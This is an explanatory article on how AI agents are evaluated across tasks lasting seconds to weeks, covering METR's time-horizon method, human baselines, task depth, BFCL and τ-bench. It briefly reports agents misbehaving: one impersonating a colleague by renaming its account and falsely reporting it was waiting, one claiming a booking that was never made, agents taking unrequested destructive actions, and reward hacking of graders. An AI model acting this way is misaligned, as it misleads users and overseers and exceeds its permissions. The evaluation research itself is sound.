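# Evaluating AI agents on tasks that take from seconds to weeks

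## Agents, tasks and the range of timescales

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps, such as searching the web, running programs, editing files and responding to the output. Researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks and scoring the results. The tasks now range from a single database lookup to software projects that would take a programmer weeks. An evaluation protocol sets which tasks are included, how often the agent tries each one, how much computing it may use, who or what judges the results, and how those judgments are converted into a score. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to cover a much wider range with a single protocol, and much of what researchers know about the problems of doing so comes from that attempt.

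### One task from instruction to score

The parts of an evaluation are easiest to see in a small coding task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one in which a program lets people log in with the password field empty. The agent has to fix this flaw.

The instruction goes first to the scaffold, the software around the model (also called a "harness"). The scaffold passes it to the model with a list of tools. Because the model cannot open a file by itself, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and its inputs. Here, it names the file-reading tool and a path in the folder that holds the login code. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the file's contents to the model. The model then makes a call to edit the code and another to run the program's tests, and it may edit the code again if a test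 fails. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the agent reaches its budget, the evaluators' limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money or clock time.

One complete attempt at a task is a run, also called a "trial" or "episode". A run produces a transcript, which records every step, and an outcome, which is the final state of the files and databases. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so evaluators usually want to check the database.

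A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides how well the run went. In the login example, the main grader is a pair of tests that check whether the repaired program rejects an empty password and a missing value. Anthropic adds other graders for illustration. A second language model rates the code's quality against written criteria, standard tools scan the code for type errors and security faults, one check looks for a blocked login in the security log, and another confirms that the agent read the code, edited it and ran the tests. Real coding evaluations are usually simpler, with tests for correctness and a model's rating for quality.

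A single run is weak evidence because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its runs at a task, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and combine the results over a task suite, the full set of tasks used for a measurement.

The resulting score belongs to the model and the scaffold together. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. (They reserve the word "agent" for the model and the way it is prompted. Anthropic, like most evaluators, means the combination.)

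### Four bands of human time

Evaluators usually describe a task's length by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it, regardless of what the agent does. They mostly measure this by paying professionals to do the task and timing them. Agent tasks fall into roughly four bands of human time.

Some tasks take a person seconds. When a customer wants to know where a parcel is, for example, the agent has to make one tool call, choosing the order-lookup function and putting the right order number in the right field. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, used 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Some are simpler than a tool call. One is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, and a person needs about three seconds to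 pick "run.sh".

Fixing a small bug takes minutes. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent has to find and fix an error in the input files for a simulation of moving molecules, which takes a human nine minutes. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of a 20- or 30-line script that processes a small table of data in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An experienced data scientist might need a few minutes to write it and a junior one as much as half an hour, so the time band a task falls in can depend on who is timed.

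Rein described a task that takes machine-learning engineers roughly eight hours to do decently. The agent receives a neural network with its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs, scrambled in an unknown way, and has to repair them by analysing the data or training the network further. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take around one hour, and they regard an eight-hour task as a valuable piece of software work.

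Some tasks are projects that take days to weeks. A hypothetical example is rebuilding a large program in a different programming language so that every feature behaves as before, which would take a good programmer two 40-hour weeks. The longest task in the 2025 paper takes a human 30 hours.

The four bands span more than four orders of magnitude, from a tool call that takes a person ten seconds to work that takes two 40-hour weeks, or 288,000 seconds, which is 28,800 times as long. The 2025 suite has an even wider range if one counts from its shortest tasks, since 30 hours is 108,000 times one second.

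A task is long in this sense only if its parts depend on one another. METR explains in the questions and answers on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

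### Human time and running time

Human time differs from the time an agent spends on a task. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, look fewer things up and often write in one go what a programmer would build in stages. A task with a human time of two hours may therefore take an agent much less time. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company that hosts the model and the details of the set-up.

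The confusion matters most for the field's main metric, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when evaluators predict that the agent will succeed on such tasks at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

How long an agent can keep working is different from how long its task would take a person. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application. Those 30 hours are Claude's running time. A person might have needed far longer to build the same application, and a slow or confused agent could run for 30 hours on a job that a person would finish in an afternoon.

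The time a task takes a human is also different from the number of steps involved. An expert may think about a task for hours and then complete it with three commands. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon by steps, as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, which is also a reasonable definition.

### Why evaluators want one protocol for every band

Evaluators have three reasons to connect results on tool calls with results on long projects, although testing them separately would be simpler.

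As developers improve their models, scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, and someone builds a harder one. After a few rounds of this, as Rein told AXRP, comparing a model from 2017 with one from 2025 meant comparing the difficulty of two different benchmarks by feel. A common scale allows a numerical comparison. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% time horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, at two seconds and that of o3, released in 2025, at about 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300. A benchmark whose tasks were all of similar length could not have measured both. The two models were not tested in quite the same way, however. GPT-2 fails completely inside a modern scaffold, so evaluators have to use other methods, such as comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

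A measure that covers many years can also be used for forecasting. The horizons in the 2025 paper doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A naive extrapolation of that trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for agents that succeed half the time on software tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. Several well-known forecasts of AI progress use the same data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites usage data from OpenAI and Google to argue that they greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks agents can handle. The dispute is about how far benchmark results carry over to ordinary work.

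Developers also tie safeguards to measured capabilities. METR's main worry is that AI systems will take over much of the work of AI research and speed it up, perhaps faster than anyone can check the results. Anthropic has set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Rodriguez reports, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring AI development inside the company. When METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026, it estimated that progress on easily measured tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An important part of the evidence was a series of test scores for every model Anthropic had built. The models had tests in common, so their scores could be compared, and the scores began to climb about twice as steeply around October 2025.

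### What the protocol has to settle

A protocol for all four bands must specify the scale of task length, the number of runs, the statistical fit, the budget, the grader and the source of the tasks. A choice of any of these that is sensible for one band can be unsuitable for another.

Timing ten people on a ten-second task takes 100 seconds of labour, while timing ten people on the two-week rebuild takes 800 hours, nearly a third of the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind Kwa and colleagues' entire paper. Evaluators can therefore easily measure human time on short tasks, but on long ones they have to rely on fewer attempts or on estimates.

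An evaluator should repeat a tool call hundreds of times, which costs little, because an agent that makes many such calls in a row needs each one to be highly reliable. METR runs each task six times, which suits a 50% horizon. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

METR's fitted curve relates success to the logarithm of human time, so every tenfold increase in task length counts as an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

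A fixed token budget can bias results against long tasks. Rein mentioned a limit of something like 8 million tokens per run in 2025. A single tool call uses a negligible part of that, but a two-week project might use all of it, and the run would then count as a failure even if the agent was on the right track. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens, which matters mainly for long tasks.

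Graders also suit some task lengths better than others. A program can compare a tool call with the correct one, and tests can confirm that a bug is fixed. But if the two-week rebuild is graded with one pass-or-fail test, an agent that reproduced 95% of the features gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing. Chen and colleagues found across their survey that a single verdict at the end carries less information as tasks grow longer. Some open-ended work has no automatic test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This kind of grading takes too much expert time to use on thousands of tool calls.

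One person can write dozens of ten-second questions in a day, but long tasks are scarce and easy to get wrong. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its suite from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking, which means exploiting the grader to get a high score without doing the work. The next month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. A suite can put an upper limit on an agent's ability only if it includes tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the suite's ceiling, the point where the hard tasks run out. METR's confidence interval for that model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out, so the model could be able to handle less than a day's work or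 more than a week's. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR's update that month added tasks with estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite.

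## Human time as the common scale

Evaluators need one measure of task length to compare a tool call with a two-week project. METR uses the time a task takes a human. Other researchers count the agent's actions, its tokens or the minutes it runs, or they divide the task into stages and count how many must happen in order.

### Actions, tokens and minutes

Actions, tokens and running time are easy to measure because every run logs them, but a run can be long because the agent is lost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the next 81 turns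 it reported that it was still waiting. In 98 actions over 22 minutes, its only changes to the outside world were the new account name and the message to the wrong person, and it never copied the repository.

This task was long by number of actions, but asking a question, copying a repository and starting a server is a small job. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of a particular run, since repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Similarly, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that spends 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at the same part. Token counts are no better as a measure of task length. In Vending-Bench, where agents manage a simulated vending business, they use more than 20 million tokens per run on simple decisions.

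An agent's running time depends on the model. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 105 tasks in a terminal, where an agent types commands and reads the computer's replies. A typical run took GPT-6.1 Sol 32 turns and 5.7 minutes. MiMo-V2.6-Flash took 48 turns and 39.5 minutes, and completed a smaller share of the work. If running time were the measure of task length, the same task would be about seven times as long for MiMo-V2.6-Flash as for GPT-6.1 Sol.

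### Stages and chains of stages

An evaluator can instead divide the task into the stages it requires, each of which a grader can check separately. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting these stages is not enough, because the count leaves out whether they depend on one another. A hundred independent renames in a program make a hundred stages, while a migration to a new database design may have only four, each building on the one before. The agent changes the schema (the definition of the tables), then the code that stores the data, then the interface through which other programs reach it, and finally those programs. Counting actions would miss this difference, because one shell command can change hundreds of files while an obscure bug can take dozens of turns to find.

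Peng and colleagues recommend reporting both the total number of stages and the number in the longest chain of dependent stages. The renames would score 100 and 1, and the migration 4 and 4. They acknowledge that both numbers depend on how the designer divides the task. Splitting the interface work into five successive stages would double both of the migration's scores without adding any work.

Huang and colleagues get around this by counting turns under pressure. They define a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent can choose its next commands only after reading the last output. In their notation,

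D\* = min over π of max over e of n(π, e),

where π is a strategy, e is one of the starting states that the instruction leaves open, and n is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. Depth is therefore how many turns the best strategy needs in the least convenient starting state. A hundred renames have a depth of 1, since one script can do them all. An unfamiliar error message adds a turn, because the agent has to see it before deciding what to do.

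To estimate the depth of 734 tasks from six existing datasets, Huang and colleagues told two models that they had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns and stopped each run at its cap. A task's estimated depth was the smallest cap at which either model passed. Of the 296 solved tasks that came from automatic generators, 94% had a depth of three or less. One generated dataset, TMax, has a reported average of 16.3 turns per task, yet in nearly nine out of ten of its solved tasks a model could send every command in its first turn without reading any output.

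Depth is also related to difficulty. Among the tasks that people had written or reviewed, deeper ones had lower pass rates for other models even when the amount of work was similar (a rank correlation of −0.31). The ordinary turn count had no clear relation to pass rates once depth was known. This is good evidence against using turn counts, but depth is limited as a common scale because it can be measured only on tasks that some model has passed. The audit's statistics rest on the 401 of 734 tasks that its main model solved. The estimates also depend on which models are used. Adding the second model lowered the depth of a quarter of the existing tasks on which it ran.

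The main advantage of human time is that it can be measured even on tasks that every agent fails, and it does not change when a new model comes out. It also applies equally well to a database lookup and a two-week rebuild, and it correlates with how often agents succeed.

Human time alone does not distinguish the renames from the migration. If each rename takes 30 seconds, all hundred take 50 minutes, which might be as long as a small migration. But METR counts something as one task only if nobody can trivially split it into independent pieces, which is also why a thousand mathematics problems don't count as one long task. Under this rule, the renames would be a 30-second task done a hundred times, and the migration would be one 50-minute task. The rule also excludes searching for a few facts in ten million words of text, because many readers or parallel calls to a model could share the search.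 The word "trivially" leaves room for judgement. Several programmers could rebuild parts of a large program side by side, and the rule gives no threshold at which the project would stop counting as one task.

### How METR times a task

METR uses the term "human baseline" for a timed attempt by a person. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these baselines in their 2025 paper. Their suite combined three sets of tasks, and each needed a different timing method.

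HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They received the same instructions and tools as the agents and worked in the same computing environment. METR recorded their screens and sound so that reviewers could catch cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. It asked people to work as quickly as possible and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating the others' times.

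METR then set the failed attempts aside and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because times on the same task are skewed, with a few people taking far longer than the rest, and because it predicted agents' success better. Nine months after the paper, one of its main contributors at METR estimated in a note on the method's limitations that using ordinary averages would increase task lengths by about 25%.

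If a task had no successful attempt, the researchers estimated its human time from test runs that had not followed the strict rules and from the measured times of similar tasks. They did this for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks.

METR wrote the 66 very short tasks itself and named them Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). In some, a person chooses which team should investigate an alert or which file to open. In others, the person completes one word of code or does a small calculation. METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for timing a two-second task. METR employees with relevant expertise therefore did the tasks on a special web page, where the clock started after the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Each multiple-choice task had four timed attempts and each fill-in task had three. The writers did not look at model performance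 while drafting the tasks, and they dropped 5 of the original 71 because more than one person failed them.

The remaining seven tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of hard research-engineering problems in machine learning. METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, and rated every task at eight hours rather than measuring how long people took to solve it. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR let these people use AI tools, which may have raised the score agents must match.

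The three timing methods do not measure quite the same thing. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute HCAST task may therefore contain only two and a half to seven and a half minutes of actual work, whereas SWAA times exclude reading the general instructions.

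### What the failed attempts would add

Of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. Leaving out the failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who fail are often those who would have needed the most time.

Suppose four programmers attempt a task with a limit of eight hours. One finishes in 2 hours and another in 4.5, while the other two run out of time. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 3 hours. If the other two would have finished in 9 and 16 hours without the limit, the geometric mean of all four times would be 6 hours. An agent that succeeds on half its runs at this task would therefore get credit for a three-hour task instead of a six-hour one.

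Tasks that depend on a lucky guess have the same problem, since only the people who guess correctly have their times counted. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. They say they may therefore be underestimating the pace of AI progress.

They left failures out for two reasons. It would have taken many more attempts to work out how people's chance of success grows with time on each task. Many failures also had little to do with the task's difficulty. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme encouraged quick guesses and giving up, because contractors could often earn more by moving on to another task.

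Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for the agents, and the result shows how much the failures could matter. The contractors' horizon was about an hour and a half, though one would expect about eight hours because METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. METR's later note mentions survival analysis as an alternative, a statistical method that would treat a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Using it would lengthen METR's times.

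### Who the timed people are

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the sample of people. METR recruited the HCAST engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The 140 engineers each tried about four tasks, and METR's paper had around three completion times per task from successful attempts, many of them from the same individuals. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from about three members of one social network per task to all software engineers, let alone all people.

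He also finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour in a study of how long they take. People earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. The fastest person on a task earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time everyone spent on it. At $75 an hour, on a task that people spent four hours on average, that bonus is $300, while taking an extra hour earns $75. Someone with a good chance of being fastest should therefore hurry, but someone who has already fallen behind gains by going slowly. Together with the incentive to give up early, this makes it hard to tell whether the pay scheme made the times longer or shorter.

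METR's note on limitations comes closest to a reply, although it does not mention Witkin. METR accepts that most tasks have few baselines and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. It defends the main result with a sensitivity analysis, in which adding random errors to the task times barely changed the estimated trend because the errors mostly cancel out over more than a hundred tasks. METR also argues that because the tasks' lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the doubling time.

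This answer works well for the trend in horizons but poorly for their absolute length. If METR's contacts work twice as fast as ordinary engineers, all the measured times are half what they should be, so every agent's horizon is also halved and the doubling time doesn't change. The random noise in the sensitivity analysis cannot reveal a bias shared by everyone who was timed. Witkin's objection is therefore stronger against a claim such as "this model has a two-hour horizon" than against the claim that horizons double every seven months.

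The choice of people can change the level by much more than a factor of two. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's code repositories and compared the repository's maintainers with outside contractors. In the four cases with comparable times, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer fixed a missing-file error in 5 minutes, while a contractor needed 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before it was usable. The contractors had to look up tools that the maintainers used every day.

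Agents succeeded on these issues about as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, and less often than the maintainers' times would suggest. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in less than five minutes, a contractor took 93 minutes, and the models failed in all of about 30 runs. The models seemed to know the tools but to struggle with the wider context of the codebase.

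METR accordingly describes its two-hour tasks as ones a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. At the ratios from the repository, someone who knew the project would need only 7 to 24 minutes, but those ratios probably don't apply to METR's suite, because its designers chose tasks that need little background knowledge. Four comparisons are also too few for a reliable conversion. Even so, the ratios show that a human time is incomplete without a description of the person it refers to.

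### Long tasks without measured times

METR's procedure works best on tasks that people finish quickly and usually succeed at, and long tasks meet neither condition. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26. In the original suite, 6 of the 14 tasks in that range had baselines. Kwa and colleagues also list six RE-Bench tasks with baselines, so these may be the same six, which METR rated at eight hours by rule. The January 2026 update also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks of various lengths.

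The cost of timing people explains much of this. Kwa and colleagues value an hour of expert work at $143.61, based on the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer. Three people who each spend two 40-hour weeks on a project work 240 hours, which costs $34,466 at that rate. If only half of the attempts succeed, as in METR's study, getting three successful completion times would cost about $69,000. A suite of thirty such projects would cost more than $1 million even if every attempt succeeded. At the hourly rates Witkin reports, three attempts at one project would still cost $12,000 to $24,000 before bonuses for a single data point.

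Estimated times are a more serious problem for recent results than for old ones. METR's note cites a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if it has systematically over- or underestimated its long tasks. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so a twofold error at the long end would add or remove only one of them. Newer trends cover a much smaller range. In the January update, two models that METR had added to its results during 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, had horizons of 60 and 320 minutes, an increase of 2.4 doublings. If the long tasks really took half as long as METR had estimated, up to one of those doublings would be due to the error in human times.

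### Substitutes for timing people

METR gets little help from other benchmarks, because few report clearly how long their tasks take people. Chen and colleagues checked the original papers for roughly fifteen well-known agent benchmarks and found that only GAIA, a test of general assistants, gives a clear human time for each difficulty level. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard coding problems, gives only "hours to days". The papers that introduced SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, which test coding, web browsing and computer use, give no human times.

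The simplest substitute is to ask experts how long a task would take. SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 real coding problems, includes estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues used these estimates to calculate time horizons, they got a doubling time of about 70 days for recent models, compared with 143 days on their own suite. They suspect the estimates caused the difference, because the annotators seem to have underestimated how long contractors need, especially for the easiest problems. This makes weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep. Underestimating every problem by the same factor would not have changed the doubling time.

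Price is another possible scale, since a job that takes longer should cost more. SWE-Lancer contains about 1,400 freelance software jobs with the amounts clients paid. According to METR's note, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. The METR researcher who wrote the note does not know why.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to infer human time from the results of AI models. Their method uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare exam questions and the people who answer them. It models the chance that a model passes a task as

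P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A computer fits all these values at once from a table of which models passed which tasks.

The difficulty scores, b, have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues relate them to human time by plotting b against the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks and fitting a straight line. Each one-point increase in b corresponds to a human time 2.26 times as long, so a task three points harder than a typical one-hour task would take about 11.5 hours. They can then use the line to estimate human times for untimed tasks from other benchmarks.

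The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. That is a close fit for a suite that runs from seconds to hours, but the line's estimate for an individual task can still be several times too high or too low. Liu and colleagues also find that horizons double about every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's result, but it is only partly independent because METR's times set the scale, so any bias in those times carries over.

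BRIDGE also assumes that tasks that are hard for models take people a long time. It would therefore greatly overestimate the time needed to add comments to ten files, which a maintainer finished in minutes but models kept failing to do. If no model has ever passed a task, the only evidence of its difficulty is that they all failed, so Liu and colleagues excluded such tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. BRIDGE can therefore fill in human times for tasks within current models' reach, but it cannot replace human baselines on tasks still beyond them, which are the ones METR most needs.

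Language models can also estimate human time. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising shapes among scattered points. Its developer could not afford to time people, so he or she asked four language models how long a median AI researcher would take to reach five different scores on each problem. The developer gave the models a full task description and, where available, examples of code that had reached various scores. Based on these estimates, the 50% horizon rises from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

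The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The developer had estimated times for three of the problems before seeing the models' answers, and those estimates were a third of the models' for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. Adjusting all the times to match the developer's estimates lowers the horizons by a factor of roughly three to eight, which would put Claude Opus 4.6 between 5 and 13 hours. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 to 5.7 months. The benchmark has no measured human time for any of its 17 problems, so it cannot show whether Claude Opus 4.6 can handle about a day of a researcher's work or nearly a week.

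## Testing tool calls and tasks of a few minutes

Short tasks are cheap to time, run and grade. But good agents now get most of the shortest tasks right, so evaluators have to measure rare failures. They can't do that if the test itself contains more mistakes than the agent makes.

### Three ways to check a tool call

Suppose a customer asks where order 1042 is, and the agent has to call an order-lookup function with that number. An evaluator can compare the agent's call with a reference call written in advance. Comparing the calls as plain text would reject some correct calls over harmless differences, so evaluators often parse both calls into syntax trees, which separate the function's name from each of its arguments. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this method tolerates differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about data types.

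The evaluator can also execute the call and check what it returns. This gives credit to an agent that finds the order through the customer's email address instead of the order number. A third option is to ignore the calls and compare the final state, such as the contents of the shop's database, with the state that the reference calls would have produced.

These checks can disagree about the same call. If the agent swaps two digits and looks up order 1024, the call doesn't match the reference, but it runs without an error and returns the details of somebody else's parcel. A check of the final state passes the agent, because a lookup doesn't change the database. The checks also disagree when an agent deletes a file and then recreates it, since the final state is right but the calls don't match the reference.

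Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a case where a state check rewarded inaction. A simulated customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the answer key did not require the return and the database had not changed.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

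*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard benchmark for tool calls. The benchmark's early versions mostly test single requests. The model has to fill in one function's arguments, choose among several functions, make several calls at once, or recognise that no available function fits. Version 3 added conversations with several turns, and version 4 added web search and memory. According to a personal guide by jonathanding, who read the weights from the benchmark's code, the older categories now make up only 30% of the total score.

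Even small models score close to the maximum on the early categories. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model got 95.5% of simple Python calls right but scored only 21.9% on the multi-turn conversations.

Those 200 conversations involve eight simulated services, including a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. Each conversation has four variants, including one that withholds a function the agent needs and one that leaves out a piece of information. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined how BFCL grades the conversations. After each turn, a program compares the visible state of the services with the state the reference calls produce. It also checks that the agent obtained every result the reference calls returned, which would catch the lookup of order 1024.

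Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 64.9% across the four variants, behind Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model specialised in tool calls, at 70.1%. Kovalenko and Redchych had $100 for commercial models and did not test the largest ones. BFCL does not penalise extra calls as long as the visible state ends up correct, so they rescored the same runs and failed any conversation in which the agent repeated a change or did something destructive that nobody had asked for, such as deleting a file, messaging someone or spending money. Sonnet's score fell to 59.1% and Llama-xLAM-2-8B's to 53.6%, which put Sonnet ahead.

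BFCL also penalises caution. Its simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, so an agent that stops to ask before deleting something fails the turn. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points, but most of the other models' scores barely changed. Even with this user, agents rarely asked for permission. No model completed more than 6 of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call with the user's approval for every such call.

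### The τ-bench family

τ-bench simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while following a written company policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, grade the agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the intended result. The retail part has 115 tasks, such as changing an address or exchanging a product. As *CAST* (2026) describes it, the shop has 500 users and 1,000 orders, and 7 of the agent's 15 tools can change data. An airline part has 50 tasks. The next version, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, so the agent may have to guide someone through a repair.

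In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. Scores on the telecom part have since approached the maximum. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on its *Tau2 Telecom* page.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, builds customer-service agents and has responded with harder tasks. Its *τ³-Bench* includes a bank whose policies are spread over 698 documents. When Sierra announced it, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. Giving the model exactly the documents it needed raised its score only to 40%, so finding the right policy was only part of the difficulty.

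### Succeeding every time

A customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time it comes up. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt,

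pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 43%, while the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is above 99.99%. Pass@k is a sensible measure when somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. It is a poor measure for refunds, because the customer gets whatever the agent does first.

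Evaluators estimate both pass^k and pass@k from more than k runs of each task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if six of eight runs succeed, there are 28 pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 54%, and at least one succeeds in 27, so pass@2 is 96%. The evaluator then averages each estimate over all tasks.

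Agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 50%, while an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task on any attempt has a pass^8 of 0.4%. METR found a mixture of these two patterns in GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

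A consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one, because an agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time. On the Princeton University leaderboard *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a higher score for repeating its outcomes (0.69) than an agent with 72.3% accuracy (0.58).

### How many runs high reliability takes

If an agent's true failure rate is f, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%:

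(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

About 300 runs without a failure therefore support a claim of 99% reliability, and about 3,000 support 99.9%. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the evaluator needs about 470 runs to support 99%. METR's six runs per task are far too few for such claims about a single task, because even if all six succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 39%.

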